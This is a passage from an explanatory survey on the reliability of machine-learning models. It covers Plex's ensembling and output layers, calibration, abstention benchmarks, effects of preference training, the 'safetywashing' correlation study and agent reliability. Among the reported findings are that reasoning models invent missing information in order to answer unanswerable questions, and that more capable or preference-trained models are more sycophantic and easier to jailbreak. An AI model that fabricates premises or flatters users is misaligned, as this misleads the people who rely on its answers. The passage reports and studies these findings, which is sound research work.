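PLEX combines several of these ideas in one model. Tran and colleagues start with a transformer pretrained on a very large dataset, then add a form of ensembling that takes little compute and a different final layer. The image version is called ViT-Plex and the text version is called T5-Plex.

The ensembling method is BatchEnsemble. An ordinary ensemble of four networks stores four complete sets of weights. In BatchEnsemble, the members share one weight matrix $W$ in each layer, and member $i$ adjusts it with two short lists of numbers, $r_i$ and $s_i$:

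$$W_i = W \circ (r_i s_i^{\top})$$

The symbol $\circ$ means that corresponding entries are multiplied. If $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, four separate networks need four million weights for this layer. Four BatchEnsemble members share one million weights and add 2,000 each, for a total of 1,008,000. The members can still learn to respond differently to the same image, and the model averages their predictions. Tran and colleagues save more computation by using the method only in some of the later layers.

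For the final layer of the image model, they use a heteroscedastic layer, which lets the amount of noise in the labels vary from image to image. A photograph of a desk might reasonably have the label "monitor" or "desktop computer", while a photograph of a zebra leaves little room for disagreement. An ordinary final layer computes one list of logits $f(x)$. The heteroscedastic layer also learns how uncertain these logits are and which of them tend to vary together, and stores this in a matrix $\Sigma(x)$. It then averages the probabilities over many random versions of the logits:

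$$p(y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\Sigma(x))}\left[\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{f(x)+\epsilon}{\tau}\right)\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is a temperature. For the desk, the random versions sometimes give a higher probability to one label and sometimes to the other, so averaging splits the probability between them.

The text model uses a Gaussian process layer, which makes the model less confident about inputs that lie far from its training data in feature space. For each input, this layer estimates a logit $m$ and a variance $v$ that grows with distance from the training data. With two classes, a common approximation gives the probability

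$$p \approx \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-m/\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}\right)}$$

An input with $m = 4$ gets a probability of 0.98 if it is close to the training data and $v$ is nearly zero. With the same $m$ and $v = 10$, the probability falls to 0.86. An ordinary final layer would give both inputs 0.98.

To test how much each part contributes, Tran and colleagues ranked variants of their large image network on 139 metrics. Every addition they tried improved the network's average rank, and the combination of BatchEnsemble and the heteroscedastic layer ranked best. BatchEnsemble worked better when they used it in both pretraining and fine-tuning. The new final layers helped about as much when added only for fine-tuning, so a developer can attach one to an existing pretrained model.

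Ranks don't show the size of an improvement, since a variant that won every metric by a hundredth of a point would have a perfect rank. The calibration results are more informative. Compared with networks that had no additions, Plex roughly halved the average ECE on ordinary test images, where it was already below 2.5%, and lowered it by about three percentage points on shifted images. The improvement on shifted images was about the same whether the networks were trained on JFT, Google's private image collection, or on the public ImageNet-21k, so the added parts contribute something that more data does not supply.

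A larger network and a larger pretraining collection also each raised the overall reliability score. To test the collection's size separately, the researchers pretrained networks on either 300 million or 4 billion JFT images, then showed them ten labelled examples of each ImageNet class. After one million training steps, accuracy was 72.1% with the smaller collection and 72.7% with the larger. After four million steps, it was 73.0% and 74.6%. Doubling the training again with the smaller collection brought no further improvement.

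The large Plex was slightly better than the small one at error detection on ImageNet, but worse on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the AUROC for error detection rose with size, from 86.7% for the small version to 87.7% for the large one. On CIFAR-10, it was 93.6% for both the small and base versions and 89.2% for the large one. This AUROC does not measure how many mistakes a model makes, so the large version may still be the better choice if it makes fewer.

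### Limits of the Plex results

Tran and colleagues fine-tune Plex separately on each dataset, then use its ordinary output for every task on that dataset. A clinic would still need labelled retina photographs, but it could use one model to grade them, decide when to abstain and flag unknown diseases. The researchers did not test adversarial robustness, which was the weak point of the fine-tuned models on Camelyon17.

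The strongest image models were trained on JFT, a dataset Google has not released. Tran and colleagues published versions of Plex trained on public data, but outsiders can't train the best version or check how many JFT images resemble those in the shifted test sets. The models trained on Instagram pictures had the same problem with checking for similar images.

Plex was less reliable on datasets that differ more from JFT, such as aerial images and microscope images of colorectal cancer. Its reliability showed no clear relation to the number of labelled training images in the new dataset. Tran and colleagues suggest that how much the new task differs from the pretraining images may matter more, but they didn't test this separately.

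### One general model or separate parts

Plex's strategy for reliability is to build a general model and use its output everywhere without tuning it for each task. Corso and colleagues found that most measures vary independently across models, and conclude that researchers could instead develop a technique for each measure and combine the techniques in a modular way.

The conclusion needs more support than this, because correlations across models don't show how two techniques work together. To test whether techniques A and B can be combined, one has to train four versions of a model: with neither, with each alone, and with both. If $m$ is the result on some measure, the interaction between the techniques is

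$$I = m_{AB} - m_A - m_B + m_0$$

When the interaction $I$ is zero, the combined gain equals the sum of the separate gains. When higher scores are better and $I$ is negative, the combined gain is smaller than that sum. In Zhang and colleagues' near-OOD results on ImageNet, the AUROC was 76.0% with neither AugMix nor the ASH detector, 77.5% with AugMix alone, 78.2% with ASH alone and 82.2% with both. The interaction is 2.5 points, so the combined gain was larger than the sum of the separate gains.

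Temperature scaling is the easiest technique to add. Corso and colleagues measured each of their trained models before and after scaling. Calibration generally improved, though less on the tissue samples. Scaling had no strong effect on adversarial robustness or OOD detection, and accuracy and robustness to shift did not change, as expected.

Adding a second score doesn't harm the network either. In the tests of Mucsányi and colleagues, the Mahalanobis score detected mild corruption best, while softmax confidence could rank the network's mistakes. A clinic could compute both from one network, using the first to detect a faulty camera and the second to decide which ordinary photographs a doctor should check. Each score needs its own threshold, though, and tuning the Mahalanobis score required corrupted examples, so the clinic would have to know roughly what kind of fault to expect.

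Combining methods that change training is riskier, but *SURE* (2024) is an example of success. It combines five techniques for training image classifiers:

- a version of mixup that keeps the ordinary loss on unmixed images and adds the mixed ones as a second term
- a loss that gives higher confidence to training images that the network has classified correctly more often during training
- a final layer that compares the direction of an image's features with that of each class and ignores their length
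- sharpness-aware minimisation, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss at nearby settings too
- averaging the weights from several points late in training

The last two are ways of finding the flat minima that Zhu and colleagues recommend. The combination detected errors better than the individual techniques did on several datasets and architectures. It also performed well with wrong labels, very uneven class sizes and corrupted images. But most of the five parts are meant to separate right answers from wrong ones, so the success of *SURE* shows that several methods for one task can work together. It is weaker evidence for combining one method from each of five fields.

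In *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*, Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) found that models using both ensembling and mixup were often worse calibrated than models using either alone, even though each technique usually improves calibration by itself.

The reason is that both techniques lower confidence. Mixup's blended labels, such as 70% dog and 30% cat, teach the network to make less extreme predictions. An ensemble lowers confidence when its members disagree. If $p_{ik}$ is the probability that member $i$ of $M$ gives to class $k$, then

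$$\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i} p_{ik} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}\max_k p_{ik}$$

The left side is the ensemble's confidence and the right side is the average confidence of its members. Averaging can therefore never raise confidence above the members' average, while it usually does raise accuracy. This is helpful if the members are overconfident. If mixup has already corrected them, the ensemble becomes underconfident, as in this invented example:

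| Training | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.80 | 0.88 | +0.08 |
| Ensemble | 0.82 | 0.84 | +0.02 |
| Mixup | 0.81 | 0.82 | +0.01 |
| Ensemble with mixup | 0.83 | 0.78 | −0.05 |

Ensembling changes the last column by −0.06 and mixup changes it by −0.07. Together they change it by −0.13, exactly the sum, so their effects on the difference do not interact. But both techniques correct the same fault, and together they overcorrect it, leaving a difference of −0.05, compared with 0.02 for ensembling alone and 0.01 for mixup alone. Calibration error depends on the size of the difference, not its sign, so it is higher with both techniques than with either one.

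Wen and colleagues solve this by adjusting mixup for each class during training, applying it only to classes on which the model is overconfident. Developers can also apply temperature scaling to the ensemble's final prediction. In a two-class problem, a temperature of 0.8 would raise a confidence of 0.78 to about 0.83, matching the accuracy in the example. If the developer instead scales each member before averaging, the members will be calibrated but the ensemble may again be underconfident.

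Knowing what each technique changes therefore helps predict some conflicts. Temperature scaling and an extra detection score do not change the network's answers, so they rarely conflict with other techniques. Ensembling and mixup can conflict because both reduce confidence, and adversarial training can cause problems because it changes the features that every later score depends on. Plex avoids some of these difficulties because Tran and colleagues chose its parts by testing them together. They cite Wen and colleagues' result as a sign that researchers understand such interactions poorly.

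A developer can also combine the two strategies by starting from a general pretrained network and adding temperature scaling and a separate detector afterwards. More recent evidence suggests that the general network is a good starting point. In the 2025 ranking by Hesse and colleagues, all five top models had self-supervised or semi-supervised training, and none used BatchEnsemble or either of Plex's special final layers. The best, a transformer called EVA02-B/14, had the highest accuracy of the five and kept the most of it on corrupted images and other domains. However, it kept 21% of its accuracy under attack, the least of the five. A developer who expects attackers still needs to use adversarial training on a general model of this kind, and no part added after training in these studies has replaced it.

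## Do reliability gains transfer in language models and agents?

Tran and colleagues had to fine-tune Plex separately for every dataset. A large language model usually doesn't need this step. The same network can answer medical questions, write code and, when connected to software tools, act as an agent that books flights or issues refunds. Developers who train the model further to improve it on one task change the network used for every task, so they can unintentionally affect its performance on the others.

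### Reliability tasks for a model that writes text

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes and gives a probability for its choice. A language model writes free text, and people who use the largest models through a company's servers usually can't see the probabilities behind it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after it finished a task. Researchers can calculate calibration error and AUROC from this rating as they would from a softmax probability.

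Abstention covers more situations in language models than in image classification. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, without stating the dog's weight. Knowing more about the drug would not make this question answerable. Other questions rest on a false premise, concern events after the model's training data ended, or have no agreed answer.

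Agents also have to act consistently when a request is reworded or repeated. "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" should lead to the same action. An agent given the same refund request five times might approve it three times and refuse it twice.

### Reasoning training and abstention

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. Developers train models to do this because it raises accuracy in mathematics, science and coding. The extra steps might also help with abstention, since working through a problem can reveal that information is missing.

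AbstentionBench tests this with 20 datasets that contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones. For some of the mathematics and science questions, Kirichenko and colleagues took an existing problem and deleted everything before the final question, so a model might be asked how many apples are left without any information about the apples. Another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each reply was an abstention. The main measure is abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains.

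Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the chat models they were trained from: DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The models in each pair have the same architecture and pretraining, so the comparison is close to a controlled test of reasoning training. This training reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention also got worse on mathematics and science questions, even though s1.1 became more accurate on the answerable ones. When a question lacked necessary information, the reasoning models often invented it and then solved the resulting problem.

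Raising the limit on s1.1's reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) improved accuracy, but abstention did not improve on one set of incomplete problems and got worse on another. The R1 model showed the same trend, while results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

Tülu 3's developers published a version of the models after each stage of training, which helps to locate the cause. The first stage trained the model to imitate good replies, and the second trained it to prefer the better of two replies. Both mostly improved abstention, except on questions with missing context. The third stage used reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, and it reduced abstention. This is not surprising if every training question has a correct answer, because abstaining then never earns a reward.

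Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the models have a "fundamental inability to reason about uncertainty". But a fall in recall can also mean that a model has become less ready to abstain, without becoming worse at telling which questions are unanswerable. Suppose a chat model abstains on 60 of 100 unanswerable questions and 5 of 100 answerable ones, and after reasoning training it abstains on 45 and 2. Recall has fallen from 60% to 45%, but precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, has risen from 92% to 96%. The model could have ranked the questions by how likely they were to be unanswerable in the same order both times, and only raised its threshold for abstaining. F1, which combines precision and recall, still falls from 0.73 to 0.61, so the lower F1 scores they also report don't rule out a change in threshold alone.

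Several results favour the threshold explanation. The written reasoning contained more expressions of uncertainty than the final answers. Models also abstained more often, without a significant loss of precision, when the researchers added an instruction describing when a model should not answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. On this explanation, reasoning training leaves much of the ability intact and changes how often the model uses it. That is easier to fix than a lost ability, but users who don't add the right instruction will still get confident answers to impossible questions.

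The 24% figure comes from two pairs of models from 2024 and early 2025. The judge agreed with human annotators on 88% of a sample of replies, but the sample came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which are not reasoning models. If the judge made different mistakes on the reasoning models' replies, the measured drop could be too large or too small.

Larger models did not abstain better either. Going from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters in the Llama 3.1 family had almost no effect on average abstention recall. More accurate models abstained more often on incomplete mathematics problems, but less often on questions whose answers had changed since the models were trained. A developer who tested only one of these datasets could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which one they chose.

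### Preference training and five kinds of trustworthiness

Most chat models also go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of replies, and developers train the model to produce the kind of reply that people prefer. In the usual version, the model first learns to imitate the preferred replies (supervised fine-tuning). A separate reward model learns to predict people's choices, and the language model $\pi$ then learns to maximise

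$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the predicted reward for reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and the second part keeps the model close to its fine-tuned version $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$. Some versions add a term for predicting ordinary text. The formula has no term for truthfulness or privacy, so training improves them only if they affect which replies people prefer.

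Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, measured how training affects qualities that the training data don't specifically target. They trained four small models from 2023, three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters and Llama-7B, on about 100,000 examples from Anthropic's public collection of preferences for helpful and harmless replies. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained each model separately with PPO, which uses a reward model, and with DPO, which learns directly from the preferences. The table gives the average change across the models and both methods, relative to the starting value.

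| Quality | Test | Change | Stage with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics | Recognise that an action is wrong | 31% better | Both helped |
| Toxicity | Continue a sentence that tends to draw out toxic text | Negligible | Small opposite effects |
| Stereotypical bias | Respond to a biased statement | 150% worse | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Truthfulness | Choose the true answer from four or five | 25% worse | Supervised fine-tuning |
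| Privacy | Withhold personal information on request | 12% worse | PPO or DPO |

The effects of the two training stages on toxicity cancelled out. In the training data, 5.7% of the preferred replies were above the threshold for high toxicity, and imitating the preferred replies made the models slightly more toxic. But 8.6% of the rejected replies were above the threshold, so learning from pairs of preferred and rejected replies reduced toxicity again.

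Li and colleagues suggest that the training made the models more inclined to agree with users, which would explain why they endorsed more stereotypes. The same tendency could also explain the one clear improvement, which was on the ethics test. The researchers ask the model whether an action is against human morality, and every action in the test is wrong, so a model that always said yes would get a perfect score. The training reduced the rate of wrong "no" answers from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO, but because the test has no harmless actions, one can't tell how much of this is better moral judgement.

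Li and colleagues expect similar trends in larger models, because earlier research did not find larger models to be more trustworthy in the areas that got worse. They are extrapolating from models with at most 7 billion parameters and a single preference dataset. Some developers of more capable models add safety labels to their data or use separate rewards for particular rules. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that training on general preferences doesn't reliably improve qualities that the data leave out and can make them worse.

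### Separating reliability from general capability

Scores on a reliability test may also improve for reasons unrelated to any reliability technique. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines how much of the progress on safety benchmarks could come from models becoming more capable. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety gains.

They first needed a single measure of capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, then rescaled each benchmark so that its scores had a mean of zero and a variance of one. If $B$ is the resulting table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, the capability score of model $i$ is

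$$C_i = \sum_j B_{ij}\,v_j$$

The weights $v_j$ come from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most. This sum accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' results. Ren and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between $C$ and each safety benchmark, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
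|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of replies in a conversation | 0.79 |
| AdvGLUE | Language tasks with typos, paraphrases and distractions | 0.66 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to bypass safety training | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |

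For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. A developer could therefore raise the first three scores by training a larger model, without using any technique aimed at safety. AdvGLUE is informative about robustness to rewording, but GLUE, the set of tasks it is based on, had a correlation of 0.62 with capability, so adding typos and paraphrases did not make the benchmark measure something clearly different.

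More capable models were also more sycophantic and somewhat easier to jailbreak. Capability can thus raise one safety score while lowering another.

Calibration depends on the measure. Among chat models, the Brier score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. For root mean squared calibration error, a relative of ECE, the correlation was only 0.20. The figures for 44 image classifiers on ImageNet were similar, at 0.99 and 0.15. Ren and colleagues explain the difference by splitting the Brier score for a model's chosen answer into two parts. If $c$ is the confidence and $a(c)$ is the accuracy of answers with that confidence, then

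$$\mathrm{Brier} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(a(c)-c)^2\bigr]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[a(c)(1-a(c))\bigr]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.6, while another is right 90% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.9. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the calibration part of the Brier score is zero for both. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.24 and 0.09, and they differ only because the second model makes fewer mistakes.

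Researchers can separate gains due to capability from gains due to a new technique with the subtraction that Taori and colleagues used for effective robustness. If the trend across models predicts that a new model's extra capability will raise its truthfulness score by 10 points, and the score rises by 11, the developer's new technique may account for the remaining point.

This also applies to the preference experiment. Li and colleagues measured truthfulness by accuracy on TruthfulQA, which closely tracks capability. The 25% fall may therefore mean that fine-tuning damaged the small models' general ability to answer multiple-choice questions rather than their truthfulness in particular.

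A benchmark can correlate with capability and still measure something that matters. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for its users, whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues don't deny this, but they argue that a problem that shrinks as models grow may need less research effort than one that persists. They also say that a low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good.

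The wide range of models, from Qwen 1.5 with half a billion parameters to the much larger Mixtral 8x22B, probably raises the correlations, as in the pooled surveys of image classifiers. Even if the 26 models were independent, a correlation of 0.62 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.31 to 0.81. The results describe models available in early 2024, and a new training method could change any of them.

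In the same study, chat models had a root mean squared calibration error 11.5% higher on average than base models, which have had only pretraining. Training the models for conversation apparently made their confidence less accurate.

### Capability and reliability in agents

Rabanser and colleagues studied these questions in newer models. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026 and ranging from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agents worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general tasks that involve searching the web, reading files and combining information. In τ-bench, the agent follows company rules and changes database records to handle airline customers' requests.

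Each agent attempted every task five times. If $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of successful attempts at task $t$, outcome consistency over $T$ tasks is

$$C_{\mathrm{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$$

A task gets a consistency score of 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times out of five. Two agents with 60% accuracy can therefore have very different scores. An agent that always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 scores 1, and its owner can avoid giving it the other 40. If an agent instead solves every task three times out of five, it scores 0.04, and its owner can't tell which attempts will fail.

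The researchers also measured how much of their accuracy agents kept after the researchers reworded the instructions, made some tools fail, or changed the format of the data. To assess predictability, they used the agents' confidence ratings to measure calibration and what they call discrimination, the AUROC for separating successes from failures.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but the overall reliability score rose only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The separate measures moved in different ways:

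- **Consistency** remained low. Agents tended to choose similar types of action on each attempt but carried them out in a different order, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so.
- **Calibration** improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models, although every agent was still badly overconfident on τ-bench.
- **Discrimination** generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models.
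- **Robustness to rewording** varied widely. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA.
- **Robustness to tool failures and changed formats** was already close to its maximum for most models.
- **Rule violations** on τ-bench, such as refunding the wrong amount, became less frequent.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies may have deliberately trained models for calibration and safety, but they can't confirm this because the training methods are secret. Deliberate training would fit the earlier evidence that calibration error has little relation to capability, which suggests that calibration would not have improved just because models became more capable. As with image classifiers, better calibration did not always bring better discrimination.

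Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of accuracy, but consistency partly depends on it. An agent with a 60% chance of success on every attempt will have an average consistency score of about 0.23 over five attempts per task, and one with a 90% chance will average about 0.71. An agent that always fails gets a perfect score, which will drop when it learns to succeed occasionally. Some of the advantage of small models could therefore come from failing the same hard tasks every time. The researchers give this explanation for agents whose outcomes were more consistent on GAIA's harder tasks.

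The predictability part of the overall score has a similar problem, because it is one minus the Brier score. Once an agent succeeds on more than half of its tasks, greater accuracy tends to raise this part even if the agent's confidence ratings become no more informative. Some of the small rise in overall reliability may therefore reflect better capability rather than better reliability.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that perfect capability would solve the problem, since an agent that never fails is also consistent and can truthfully report full confidence. But they point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They also accept that consistency isn't always desirable. Someone who uses a model to collect ideas may want a different answer each time.

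In this newer generation, reasoning models were generally more reliable than other models, though they were not significantly more predictable on GAIA or more consistent on τ-bench. This overall advantage is compatible with AbstentionBench's findings, because the agents worked on tasks with solutions, while AbstentionBench measures how models respond when there is no solution.

The study compares finished products, so it can't show which part of training changed which measure. It also used only one software setup for each benchmark, and an agent's scores on these measures might differ with another setup.

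### Does confidence carry over to new questions?

If a hospital checks a model's confidence ratings on questions about drug doses, whether it can safely rely on them for questions about insurance depends on how well the ratings transfer. Kirichenko and colleagues cite several studies that found limited accuracy and generalisation when models state their uncertainty in words. They also cite more encouraging work. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that, with a suitable prompt, larger models give better-calibrated estimates of whether their answers are correct. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) found that fine-tuning can improve stated uncertainty.

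In the more recent agent study, the same models rated their confidence on GAIA and τ-bench in response to similar prompts. On GAIA, most models could raise their accuracy somewhat by abstaining on low-confidence tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did so particularly well. On τ-bench, abstention worked no better than chance for most models. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 had modest success, so the gains that Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.2 showed on GAIA did not transfer.

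Part of this difference may be noise. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26. If an agent succeeds on 13 of 26 tasks and its ratings are unrelated to whether it succeeds, its expected AUROC is 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.12. Repeating each task five times reduces this error, but not as much as using 130 separate tasks would, because attempts at the same task tend to be similar.

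The faulty tasks can also make an agent look overconfident. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that solves the task correctly and reports high confidence is scored as confidently wrong. Removing the faulty tasks improved predictability for almost all the agents, and calibration improved most.

A developer can also train a separate error detector on examples of a model's successes and failures. Rabanser and colleagues note that such a detector needs labelled examples and works only for the model it was built for. To find out whether it transfers across kinds of question, the developer would have to train it on one kind and test it on another without changing its threshold.

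### Damaged text, images and sound

Some newer models take text, sound, and images or video together. If one input is damaged, the others may still contain the answer, so we might expect a capable model to compensate. Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Modality Fault Lines* with 273 multiple-choice questions and 14 models, including several Gemini models from 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash and open models such as Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. They damaged the inputs in 14 ways without removing any input entirely, for instance by deleting words, adding visual noise or muting part of the sound.

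At the strongest setting, deleting words lowered every model's accuracy by 9.5 to 13.6 points. The effect of visual noise varied more, from a drop of 3.3 points for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus to 15.7 for Baichuan-Omni-1.5. Low resolution and one kind of blur had little effect on most models. Robustness to one kind of visual damage was therefore a poor predictor of robustness to another, as it had been for image classifiers.

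The six Gemini models averaged 80.1% accuracy on clean inputs and 68.5% with visual noise, while the eight others averaged 69.2% and 57.9%. The more capable group kept its lead of about 11 points but lost about as much accuracy as the weaker group. If a model's average confidence matched its accuracy on clean inputs and did not change with noise, an 11-point loss would also raise its ECE to at least 0.11.

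When the image was very noisy, all 14 models were less accurate with lightly damaged text than with heavily damaged text. The models may rely more on text that looks mostly intact, even when the missing words matter, but Kang and colleagues warn that their results don't establish the mechanism. For a few kinds of damage, such as covering part of the image, human checkers rejected many of the strongest versions as uninterpretable. The remaining versions probably came from easier questions, so the results may understate the harm. This does not apply to visual noise, where the checkers rejected fewer than 12%.

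A model should stop answering when its inputs are damaged badly enough. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) tests robustness and abstention together by replacing the text, image or sound with material about something else. When all three inputs came from unrelated subjects, human annotators considered abstention correct in about 98% of cases. When only two had been replaced, the third usually still supported the right answer, and annotators favoured abstention in at most 4% of cases. A model trained to answer despite damaged inputs could therefore fail when all three are wrong. A model trained to abstain whenever its inputs disagree would refuse many questions it could have answered.
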